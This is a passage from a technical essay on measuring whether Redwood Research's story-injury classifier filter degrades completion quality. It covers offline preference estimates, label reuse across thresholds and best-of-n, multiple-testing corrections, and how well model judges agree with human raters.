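A single sentence shows most of the features that these lay readers care about, so contractors may be good judges of whether similar readers would mind the filter, but poor judges of whether readers with other priorities would. Suppose the filter rejects 27% of completions, and lay readers like the accepted and rejected text equally, while experts prefer the accepted text only 30% of the time. Lay readers would then give the filter a preference rate of 50%, and experts would give it 44.6%. If lay readers supplied both the stored labels and the direct evaluation, the two would agree perfectly without showing that experts prefer the rejected text.

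### A weak generator has less to lose

The Redwood generator may also have made quality easier to preserve. The team trained it on only a small part of the story archive, in alphabetical order by filename, so its training data had far too many stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler told Filan that this might have made the model worse and caused it to keep mentioning Alex Rider, and that a lower starting quality would be easier to maintain. Filan thought the paper's examples didn't suggest a major problem, and Ziegler agreed that the generator seemed okay.

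The earlier example in which every completion is either good or bad can be extended to show how much this could matter in principle. If filtering changes the share of good completions from *g* to *g*′, the filtered completion wins with probability *g*′(1 − *g*) and loses with probability *g*(1 − *g*′). With half credit for ties,

*Q* = 1/2 + (*g*′ − *g*)/2.

A filter can therefore lower the share of good completions by up to four percentage points and still score 48%. How bad that is depends on the share before filtering.

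| Good completions before filtering | Lowest share that still scores 48% | Fraction of good output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 4% |
| 50% | 46% | 8% |
| 10% | 6% | 40% |
| 5% | 1% | 80% |

If only 3% of completions were good before filtering, a filter that removed every one of them would still score 48.5%. Collecting more ratings would not reveal the problem, because the true preference rate is 48.5%. The offline estimate and a direct evaluation would both be correct, but the preference rate matters little to someone who needs the good completions.

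Real stories aren't simply good or bad, and the Redwood generator was probably not this poor. But its results don't show how much the same filter would reduce quality with a generator that usually writes well.

### Tasks with few good answers

Almost any sentence that fits the scene can continue a story. Filan suggested that this gives the generator many completions that are about equally good, whereas winning at Go requires much more specific choices. Ziegler agreed that this freedom had made it easier to maintain quality. For tasks with less freedom, he guessed that a team couldn't set such strict thresholds without a significant "alignment tax", a loss of usefulness in exchange for safety. They discussed mathematical proofs, sonnets and stories that must reach a particular ending as possible examples.

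Suppose a model writes proofs and 60% of them are correct. Many of the correct proofs use a step that the filter tends to wrongly flag as forbidden, so it rejects 40% of the correct proofs and 7.5% of the incorrect ones. Its overall rejection rate is 27%, the same as the baseline story filter's. But the share of correct proofs falls from 60% to 49%, and if readers always prefer a correct proof to an incorrect one, the preference rate is 44.7%. At the same rejection rate, the preference rate fell by less than one point for stories but would fall by more than five points for these proofs.

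The offline method can still be valid for proofs. If the stored comparisons include enough correct proofs and the raters can recognize them, the estimate should reveal the loss. But the result that a filter can reject more than a quarter of completions with almost no loss of quality wouldn't carry over. Ziegler and colleagues similarly attribute much of their system's reliability to strict thresholds that didn't significantly affect quality, and they say future work should test whether this holds for open-ended generation in general.

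A reader commented on the May 2022 post that Redwood Research's techniques would be easier to judge on a task where wrongly rejecting safe output mattered as much as accepting unsafe output, because setting a very low threshold would be a less effective solution there. Ziegler replied that choosing such a task might have been wise, but that the four classifiers also performed similarly at noticeably higher thresholds.

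### From one sentence to a whole story

Ziegler told Filan that looking only one sentence ahead was "maybe easy mode" compared with generating a whole story. One reason is that small losses can be almost invisible in single sentences but become obvious when they add up.

Suppose a reader judges a story by the total quality of its sentences, and sentence quality follows a bell curve. If a filtered sentence beats an unfiltered one 49.4% of the time, its average disadvantage is 0.015 standard deviations of the difference between two sentences. Over *n* sentences, the total disadvantage grows in proportion to *n*, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √*n*. The story's disadvantage relative to that variation is therefore √*n* times that of one sentence.

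| Sentences in the story | Preference rate if one sentence scores 49.4% | Preference rate if one sentence scores 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 48% |
| 25 | 47.0% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 44.0% | 30.8% |
| 400 | 38.2% | 15.8% |

A filter that just met the team's minimum could thus lose more than two thirds of comparisons between stories of 100 sentences. The model is too crude to predict how Redwood's filter would perform on long stories, because it treats sentences as independent and equally damaged by the filter. But it does show that 48% per sentence can be a large loss over a whole story, even if the sentences don't affect one another.

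In practice, when the system continues its own story, each accepted sentence becomes part of the next prompt. Filan suggested that a story without violence so far might lead the generator to write more peaceful sentences, and Ziegler expected the same. The filter would then reject fewer completions, so it might reduce the quality of each new sentence less than the table assumes. But Ziegler also thought the stories would probably get boring at some point. A one-sentence comparison can't measure this, because both completions continue the same prompt, however dull it is.

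*Style over Story* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models often wrote fluent passages but had difficulty with plot coherence over long stories, character development and suspense. A filter could make any of these problems worse without making a single sentence look odd. For example, if it keeps preventing a fight that the story has been building toward, each evasive sentence may be reasonable, but the story never reaches its climax.

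The same review reports that models write less varied plots, with the same unusual elements appearing in many stories. Comparing pairs of completions misses this too, because raters don't see how often an idea appears elsewhere. Filtering could add to the repetition. When only 10% of completions for a prompt pass, each one that passes becomes ten times as likely, and frequent users would notice the same few safe continuations long before a rater did.

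Rating short passages in isolation can produce almost the same ranking of systems as rating whole documents. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches for machine translation systems and reports a Kendall's tau of 0.895 between the rankings, where 1 means that both put every pair of systems in the same order.

People in the study also rated texts whose segments didn't form a coherent document. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.778 with the ranking from coherent documents. For ten systems without tied ranks, this means that only 5 of the 45 pairs changed order. The confidence interval for tau was wide, from 0.539 to 0.911. Automatic measures of translation quality gave the same ranking for both kinds of text. Showing raters a longer text separated the systems into more distinct groups, whether or not the text was coherent.

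If the ranking of translation systems hardly changes when the documents stop making sense, short passages may be enough to rank them, but the ratings may also not be measuring coherence at all. Translation is also a favorable case because the original text supplies the plot and keeps every system close to it, while a story generator has to maintain the plot itself. Longer texts alone would therefore not be enough for a study of filtered stories, which could also ask raters directly whether the plot makes sense, whether events have consequences and whether they want to keep reading.

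The stored Redwood comparisons can't show whether readers like filtered stories as much as unfiltered ones. Their prompts come from stories written by people, while a system that writes a whole story soon has only its own filtered sentences as a prompt. Also, once two stories that begin the same way differ by a sentence, they no longer share a prompt on which to compare completions. To find out which stories readers like, a team would have to generate both kinds and ask people to read them.

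## Can one set of labels evaluate many filters?

One set of labels can evaluate many filters if the filters differ only in their rule for accepting completions. Ziegler and colleagues used one set of human comparisons to evaluate several classifiers and thresholds.

### What can change and what can't

The same labels can be reused when the threshold changes, because the threshold only affects which stored completions pass. They can also be reused with a different classifier, even one that screens for something else. Redwood's raters compared the quality of completions, so a team could use their answers to test a profanity filter, or two filters in a row. The cap on attempts can also change, since a prompt's chance of failing depends only on its acceptance rate and the number of draws.

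The one exception is a classifier trained on the stored comparisons, because it may learn which of those particular completions readers liked. It would then score well on the stored set but no better than before on new text, so the prompts used to measure quality should be kept out of the training data.

If the mix of prompts changes but the kinds of prompt stay the same, the analyst can reweight the stored labels to match the new proportions. In the earlier example, where easy prompts score 50% and hard ones score 33%, raising the share of hard prompts from 22% to half lowers the preference rate from 46.3% to 41.5%, without any new labels. Reweighting doesn't work if the system moves from fan fiction to customer emails, because none of the stored labels are for emails.

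The generator and its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, have to stay the same. If either changed, the stored completions would no longer be a sample of what the generator writes. A lower temperature makes likely words even more likely, which changes the odds of each completion even though the model is the same.

### Why reweighting fails for a new generator

In theory, importance weights can correct for a new temperature or a new model, but they quickly become useless as texts get longer. Suppose the generator chooses between two options for every token, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Halving the temperature changes these to 69% and 31%. A completion's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. For a 25-token sentence, 100 reweighted completions are about as informative as 42 ordinary ones. For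 a 200-token passage, about 1,000 are as informative as one. *VESPO* (2026), a paper about training language models on text from older versions, notes that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with length.

A filter avoids this problem. If it accepts 73% of completions for a prompt, about 73 of every 100 stored completions can be used as samples of its output, regardless of their length.

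Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They tried to use responses from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to estimate the quality of other configurations, with quality scores from GPT-5 rather than people. One configuration differed only in its random seed, so every weight should have been 1. But the recomputed probabilities were so unreliable that the effective sample size was only 26% of the number of stored responses. It was 0.6% for a version with different instructions and 0.7% for a larger model.

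They then smoothed the extreme weights, which raised these last two figures to 95% and 82% but barely improved the estimates. The smoothed estimates put two configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing stops a few responses from dominating the average, but it can't supply responses that the old model rarely wrote. Landesberg and Narayan defined a range of typical text that covers 90% of a new model's own responses. Only 49% of the stored responses fell in that range for the model with new instructions, and 19% for the larger model.

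In their formula for the smallest possible standard error, poor coverage multiplies the error by 0.9/√*β*, where *β* is the share of stored responses in the typical range. This factor is between 1.3 and 2.1 here, but the total factors they report for these two configurations are about 60 and 24. Most of the increase presumably comes from the two models giving very different probabilities to responses within the range.

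In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) report similar failures with human labels. They used labeled responses from some models to estimate how often another model would beat a pool of opponents. On Chatbot Arena data, plain importance weighting missed GPT-4's win rate by an average of 41 percentage points. Their method gives more weight to old responses that are close in meaning to the new model's, and uses the human labels to correct a model judge's scores. It reduced the error to between 3 and 5 points for GPT-4 and about 1 point for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a different benchmark, the error was still 9 or 10 points.

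This is an improvement for comparing models that differ a lot, but only the GPT-3.5-Turbo result would be accurate enough for a team that can accept a two-point loss of quality. The ranking of methods also depended on how Xiang and colleagues represented the text. When they replaced a modern embedding with simple word statistics, the error for GPT-4 fell from 8.8 to 2.3 points with an older method that combines importance weights and a model judge.

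### Comparing two filters directly

A team can also use the stored pairs to estimate whether readers prefer the output of filter G or filter H. It selects the pairs in which G accepts one completion and H accepts the other. The two completions in each of these pairs are random draws from the two filtered generators, and a reader has already compared them.

Suppose a prompt has four pairs.

| Pair | G accepts | H accepts | Reader's choice | Scores for G |
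|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | second | first | 1 |
| 2 | first | first | first | none |
| 3 | first | second | tie | 0.5 |
| 4 | both | both | second | 0 and 1 |

Pair 2 doesn't count because both filters accept the same completion. Pair 4 counts twice because either completion could be G's output and the other H's. G earns 2.5 points in four contests, a score of 62.5%.

In symbols, let *G*<sub>m</sub> and *G*′<sub>m</sub> be 1 if G accepts the first and second completions in pair *m*, and 0 otherwise, with *H*<sub>m</sub> and *H*′<sub>m</sub> defined in the same way. If *s*<sub>m</sub> is the first completion's score, G's score against H for the prompt is

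Σ<sub>m</sub> [*G*<sub>m</sub>*H*′<sub>m</sub>*s*<sub>m</sub> + *G*′<sub>m</sub>*H*<sub>m</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>m</sub>)] / Σ<sub>m</sub> [*G*<sub>m</sub>*H*′<sub>m</sub> + *G*′<sub>m</sub>*H*<sub>m</sub>].

If H accepts everything, this becomes the ordinary offline estimate for G.

Strict filters leave few usable contests. If the filters have acceptance rates *a*<sub>G</sub> and *a*<sub>H</sub>, a pair provides 2*a*<sub>G</sub>*a*<sub>H</sub> contests on average. At 10% each, that is one contest in 50 pairs, whereas comparing either filter with the unfiltered generator gives one in five. Under the Redwood rule, the team would collect 22 pairs for such a prompt, so most prompts like it would have no contest. Dropping those prompts would bias the result toward easy ones. If the team measures the acceptance rates on extra unlabeled completions, it can instead divide each prompt's total by the expected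 number of contests, which is unbiased but noisy.

The calculation is simpler for two thresholds on the same classifier, because the strict filter accepts only completions that the lenient one also accepts. The lenient filter's output then takes the place of the unfiltered output. If the lenient filter accepts 80% of a prompt's completions and the strict one accepts 60%, the strict filter would reject a quarter of the lenient filter's output, and only that quarter can move the score away from 50%.

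### Filters with equal scores can still differ

Comparing each filter with the unfiltered generator doesn't always show which filter readers prefer. Two filters can have the same preference rate against the generator even though readers clearly prefer one to the other.

Suppose the generator continues a story with a funny, tense or tender sentence, each a third of the time. Readers fall into three equal groups with these preferences, from best to worst:

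- funny, tense, tender
- tense, tender, funny
- tender, funny, tense

Each reader's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Two thirds of readers prefer funny to tense, two thirds prefer tense to tender, and two thirds prefer tender to funny.

One filter accepts only funny sentences and another accepts only tense ones. A funny sentence wins 50% of comparisons with another funny sentence, 67% with a tense one and 33% with a tender one, so the funny filter averages 50% against the unfiltered generator. The tense filter also averages 50%, but the funny filter beats it 67% of the time. The gap is smaller when the filters accept some of the same sentences. A filter that rejects only tender sentences beats one that rejects only funny sentences 54% of the time, and both still average 50% against the unfiltered generator.

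The same thing can happen when all readers agree. Take nine equally likely completions that everyone ranks from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). One filter accepts only completion 5. Another accepts 1, 6 and 8, which also have an average rank of 5. Both score 50% against the unfiltered generator, but the second filter beats the first in two comparisons out of three. So a direct comparison that disagrees with the preference rates doesn't by itself show that preferences are circular.

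Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, emphasize that a win rate is always relative to a particular opponent and set of prompts. They prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, the best possible generator is the same whichever opponent it faces. This doesn't guarantee that two imperfect generators will keep their order when the opponent changes. The model is also a strong assumption. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, it implies that A beats C about 78% of the time, which may not hold for real readers.

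According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), comparisons of language models often violate the consistency that Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings assume. But apparent cycles can be noise when win rates are close to 50%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counts a result as a tie if a model judge gives either side a 47.5% to 52.5% chance of winning. A team looking for cycles among filters needs a similar margin for ties.

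Comparing a filter with the unfiltered generator is the right way to check whether the filter has hurt quality. A direct comparison between two filters is more relevant to deciding which one to release, provided there are enough contests to measure it.

### Best-of-*n* from the same labels

Best-of-*n* releases the highest-ranked of *n* completions, without a threshold. If a safety classifier ranks them, this is the completion the classifier rates least likely to contain an injury. The unfiltered generator writes every candidate, so stored completions can be used to evaluate best-of-*n*.

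The obvious method is to draw *n* stored completions at random, note the quality of the top-ranked one, and repeat many times. A formula gives the exact average over every possible draw. Rank a prompt's *N* stored completions from lowest to highest. The completion in position *i* wins if the other *n* − 1 come from the *i* − 1 below it, so its weight is

C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *N*. With four completions and *n* = 2, there are six possible draws. The top completion wins three of them, the next wins two, the next wins one, and the lowest wins none, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

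Suppose readers have compared each of the four completions with many separate unfiltered ones. If the average scores are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, from the classifier's lowest-ranked completion to its highest, then readers like the top-ranked completion least.

| *n* | Weights, lowest-ranked to highest | Estimated preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 50% |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 41.7% |
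| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 35% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 30% |

One set of labels gives the whole curve. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, explains the method. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives the derivation. The WebGPT team took the quality scores from a second reward model, and the predictions matched human preferences well up to *n* = 64. The team expected the predictions to be too high for much larger *n*, because best-of-*n* eventually exploits the errors of any imperfect judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, studies this problem in detail.

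The formula needs an adjustment for stored pairs because it treats each completion's quality as known, while in the Redwood data quality comes from a comparison with another completion in the same pool. That opponent may be one of the *n* draws that the winner outranked, which makes it weaker than a fresh draw. This happens with probability (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1). If readers always agreed with the classifier's ranking, best-of-two would beat a fresh completion 66.7% of the time, but the formula applied to two stored pairs would give 77.8% on average. With 100 pairs, the error is only about 0.2 percentage points.

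A method in Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, can fix this. They rank each labeled response against a separate pool of unlabeled ones. If *L* of the *M* unlabeled completions rank below it, and there are no duplicates, its weight is

*n* × C(*L*, *n* − 1) / C(*M*, *n* − 1).

The opponent no longer affects the weight, so the bias disappears. The estimate is the average of weight times score over the labeled completions. This also requires fewer labels, since the classifier can rank thousands of extra completions without anyone reading them.

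The formulas assume that no two completions have the same classifier score. When scores tie, the analyst can average the weights over every way of breaking the tie. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which also computes best-of-*n* results exactly from a stored pool, shows that handling ties this way can only lower the average rank of the selected response. Without ties, the selected response outranks an average of *n*/(*n* + 1) of the generator's output. This fraction is also the highest possible preference rate for best-of-*n*, reached if readers always agree with the ranking, so best-of-two can't score above 67%.

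The formula uses the labels very inefficiently when *n* is large. It gives the top-ranked of *N* stored completions a weight of *n*/*N*, so with 100 completions and *n* = 64, a single completion gets 64% of the weight for its prompt. The 100 completions are then only about as informative as two equally weighted ones. The formula doesn't work when *n* is larger than *N*.

It is also harder to determine how far best-of-*n* moves the generator than how far a filter does. Hilton and Gao give the KL divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, assuming no ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that this is only an upper limit in general. For example, a generator that always writes the same sentence has a divergence of zero for every *n*. The limit is 0.43 for best-of-three and 0.64 for best-of-four, so both are roughly comparable to the Redwood filters at a KL of 0.5.

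### Searching and certifying with the same labels

Reusing labels makes it easy to try many filters. But every estimate contains some random error, so a team that picks the filter with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

Suppose a filter passes if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 48%. A filter whose true preference rate is exactly 48% should fail, but it will pass about 2.5% of the time. If a team tests 20 such filters on independent labels, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. With 100 filters, it is 92%. Estimates from the same stored labels tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the risk is lower when filters share labels, but it still grows with the number of substantially different filters.

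The top-scoring filter's estimate is also too high on average. With independent errors and a one-point margin of error, like that of the Redwood estimates, the top scorer among 20 equally good filters would look about 0.9 points better than it is. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for neighboring thresholds, the overestimate would be about 0.3 points.

The same problem applies to Ziegler and colleagues, although they were looking for the strictest acceptable filter rather than the highest score. A filter with a true rate of 48.5% would pass only if its estimate were at least 49%, which happens about 16% of the time. When it passes, the filter is above the minimum, but its estimate is at least half a point too high.

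Testing filters one at a time has the same problem. A team that checks the quality estimate, retrains the classifier and checks again is still using the same labels to search for a filter. After enough rounds, it may have fitted the classifier to the opinions of a few raters about a few thousand sentences.

The simplest remedy is to keep some prompts for confirmation. The team searches for a filter on one set of prompts, then tests its choice once on the other. It should divide the data by prompt rather than by pair, because comparisons of the same prompt are not independent. Splitting the labels in half widens a one-point margin of error to 1.4 points. If the chosen filter fails, testing the next candidate on the same confirmation prompts makes them part of the search. Redwood's direct evaluation served as a confirmation test because Redwood collected new ratings after choosing the thresholds.

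### Testing from lenient to strict

A team can also use all its labels for both jobs if it tests the thresholds in a fixed order. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes this method, called fixed sequence testing, for choosing the settings of any predictive model. For a filter, the team lists the thresholds from lenient to strict before looking at the labels. It tests each one in turn at the full confidence level, stops at the first failure, and chooses the last threshold that passed.

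This procedure needs no correction for multiple tests, because the team can't approve any unacceptable threshold without approving the first unacceptable one on its list. If each test has a 2.5% error rate, the team makes that mistake at most 2.5% of the time, however long the list is. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 thresholds, it would widen a one-point margin to about 1.5 points, so a filter would need an estimate of 49.5% instead of 49% to pass.

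It makes sense to test lenient thresholds first because they remove little text and are therefore the most likely to pass. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same approach for recommendations, starting with small sets that are certain to meet the requirement and enlarging them until a test fails. The procedure doesn't require quality to fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter. Testing thresholds in a poor order makes the procedure stop too early, but doesn't make it approve bad filters more often.

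The Redwood rule instead takes the lowest threshold that passes, even if a more lenient one failed. The table shows how the two rules can differ.

| Threshold | Estimate | Lower bound | Above 48%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 49.7% | 48.8% | yes |
| 0.0025 | 49.4% | 48.4% | yes |
| 0.0015 | 48.8% | 47.8% | no |
| 0.0010 | 49.1% | 48.1% | yes |

A team using the Redwood rule would choose 0.0010. With fixed sequence testing, it would stop after the failure at 0.0015 and choose 0.0025. The later pass at 0.0010 might be real or might be luck, and a team that keeps testing after a failure has more chances to pass by luck.

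The two methods choose the same threshold whenever every more lenient candidate also passes. The Redwood rule would carry the same guarantee only if the team fixed the list in advance and committed to stopping at the first failure, and the published rule includes neither condition. Neighboring thresholds accept mostly the same completions, so their estimates usually change smoothly, and the difference between the methods may rarely matter in practice.

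Four classifiers produce four lists, and each list is another chance to approve a bad filter. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle several starting points by dividing the permitted error rate among them, so each list would get a quarter of it. Once a set of thresholds has passed, the team can choose among them by any other measure, such as the rate of missed injuries, even one calculated from the same data. The guarantee covers only the claim that quality is above 48%. The estimate at the chosen threshold may still be slightly too high, because only thresholds that passed could be chosen.

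A team that uses its labels to choose *n* for best-of-*n* needs similar care. In a study of three language models, Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems. As *n* grew, the scoring model's ratings of the selected answers kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Choosing *n* by estimated accuracy is better than choosing it by those ratings, but the estimates are noisiest for large *n*, where few stored responses have much weight. They therefore calculate confidence bounds that hold for every candidate *n* at once and choose the *n* with the highest lower bound on its improvement over a single draw. If no lower bound is above zero, they keep *n* = 1.

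## Can a model judge replace the human labels?

A model judge can compare completions that no person has rated, but its errors are often larger than the one- or two-point quality losses that matter here. A team can correct the judge's average with a small random sample of human ratings, although most of the estimate's precision then comes from those ratings.

A judge is most useful where stored labels are unavailable, such as for a new generator, for whole stories, or for prompts where no stored completion passes the filter. For each prompt, the team takes one completion that the filter released and draws another from the unfiltered generator. If the filter would accept both, the pair counts as a tie without a comparison. Otherwise the judge compares them, and the average score of the accepted completions in these comparisons estimates *w*. The preference rate is then *Q* = 1/2 + (1 − *a*)(*w*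 − 1/2).

Some judges are reward models, which give each completion a numerical score. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, convert two such scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a probability that people prefer the first completion:

1/(1 + *e*<sup>*r*₂ − *r*₁</sup>).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a one-point advantage into a 73% chance of winning. Other judges are general-purpose language models. They can score each completion separately (pointwise judging) or read both and pick one (pairwise judging).

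### Why the same generator makes judging hard

A judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still rank two chatbots, given enough comparisons, if one gives correct answers far more often than the other. A filtered generator and its unfiltered version differ much less. Both draw completions from the same model and prompt, and Redwood's readers preferred the accepted completion to the rejected one about 48% of the time.

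Averaging over many prompts removes the random variation in a judge's answers, but random mistakes still pull the result toward 50%. Suppose there are no ties and the judge agrees with readers in a fraction *p* of mixed pairs, whichever completion they prefer. The judge's version of *w* is then

*w*<sub>J</sub> = 1/2 + (2*p* − 1)(*w* − 1/2).

If a filter rejects 27% of completions and readers prefer the accepted text only 40% of the time (*w*), its true preference rate is 47.3%, below Redwood's 48% minimum. A judge that agrees with the human labels 73% of the time would put *w* at 45.4% and the preference rate at 48.8%, so the filter would pass. At 60% agreement, the estimated preference rate would be 49.5%. More judge comparisons would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

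### Agreement across prompts and within them

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well judges choose among responses to the same prompt. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four serious responses to each. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each response separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores stored from an earlier evaluation. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so the test doesn't directly measure agreement with people.

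Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

The overall figure was higher because most of the variation was between prompts (74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference). Suppose two responses to an easy question deserve 90 and 88, and two responses to a hard one deserve 50 and 48. A judge that gives them 88, 90, 48 and 50 has an overall correlation above 0.99 but picks the worse response both times. The preference rate depends only on comparisons within a prompt, so agreement about which prompts are easy doesn't help estimate it.

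Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that always choosing the best response would have made over choosing at random, a share Landesberg calls the recovery. GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance. If quality and judge scores are normally distributed without ties, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 corresponds to agreement on about 59% of pairs.

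GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs. When the scores differed, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers the agreement to 55.2%.

Pairwise judging recovered much of this lost information. Landesberg ran both methods on the same 7,000 pairs, again with GPT-5.

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
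|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties as coin tosses | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the pointwise scores tied but the reference favored one response. Pairwise judging picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could tell many of these responses apart, but its pointwise scores were too coarse to show the difference. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest gaps in quality to 94.1% for the largest. The table makes both methods look slightly better than they are, because 500 of the pairs matched a serious response with a deliberately bad one.

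Pairwise judging did not always help. In a stricter test, judges compared every pair among four responses, and the response with the best record was selected. Recovery was lower than with pointwise scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's pointwise recovery was nearly four times its recovery in the main test, so the recovery rate on one set of prompts is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

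The judge also matters. Landesberg compared five on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge had a higher overall correlation than within-prompt correlation, and ranking by overall correlation put Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini in the wrong order for within-prompt agreement. Easy comparisons can inflate the overall correlation further. Adding the deliberately bad responses to the main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating similar responses.

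The test closest to the filter problem was a pilot with 24 prompts and four responses to each, all from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot is too small for a reliable estimate, and it measures agreement with another model, not with human labels. It suggests, though, that when all the responses come from one generator, the overall correlation can greatly overstate how well a judge compares responses to the same prompt.

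Rescaling the scores wouldn't fix this. A calibration that always maps higher scores to higher scores leaves every comparison unchanged, including ties. Across the five judges, this calibration raised the overall correlation by an average of 23% but barely changed recovery.

### How well do judges predict which stories people like?

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from a shared prompt. They counted the story with more upvotes as the one people preferred.

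Upvotes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues removed some of the other influences. They required each story to have at least 10 upvotes and the winner to lead by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the more recent story, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. The longer story initially won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

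Each off-the-shelf judge saw every pair in both orders, and the team averaged the results.

| Judge | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

Reward models that the team trained on 43,827 other pairs from the forum did better, reaching 78% agreement. Having a trained judge write out its reasoning first lowered agreement to 72%. Landesberg also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy on chatbot responses, from 39% to 35%. Newer versions of the off-the-shelf judges in the table may do better.

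These comparisons are within a prompt, so they are more relevant to a filter than an overall correlation is. But the stories average 550 words and have different authors, so they may differ in quality and style much more than two sentences sampled from one model.

Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on generated stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. When 46 people compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, they chose the higher-ranked one 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works on new stories, and the result is above the 50% expected from chance. But these stories were the extremes of 64, and two random ones would usually be harder to rank. Some of the shortfall from 100% must also come from disagreement among the readers, which no judge could remove.

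The reward model scored close to chance on four of five outside tests of writing (47% to 54%) and 67% on the fifth. Many of these tests compare edited drafts of machine-written text. A team that wants a model to judge single sentences of fan fiction would therefore have to test it on that kind of text.

### Where a judge's ties come from

Human raters declare a tie when they can't choose, but a judge's ties depend more on how the team sets it up. In Landesberg's matched test, GPT-5's tie rate was 59.8% when it scored each response separately. The rate was 3.9% when it read both responses and had an explicit tie option, which it was told to use only if they were truly indistinguishable.

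A team can also define ties by a margin. In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) convert an automatic score into a probability that the first text wins, then set two cutoffs. A probability above the upper cutoff counts as a win, one below the lower cutoff counts as a loss, and anything between them is a tie. They chose the cutoffs by trying different values on a separate set of human comparisons.

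Swapping the order of the two texts gives a third kind of tie. Many judges tend to favor whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, show each pair twice, once in each order, to a judge that must pick a winner. If the judge picks a different text the second time, they call the pair a tie.

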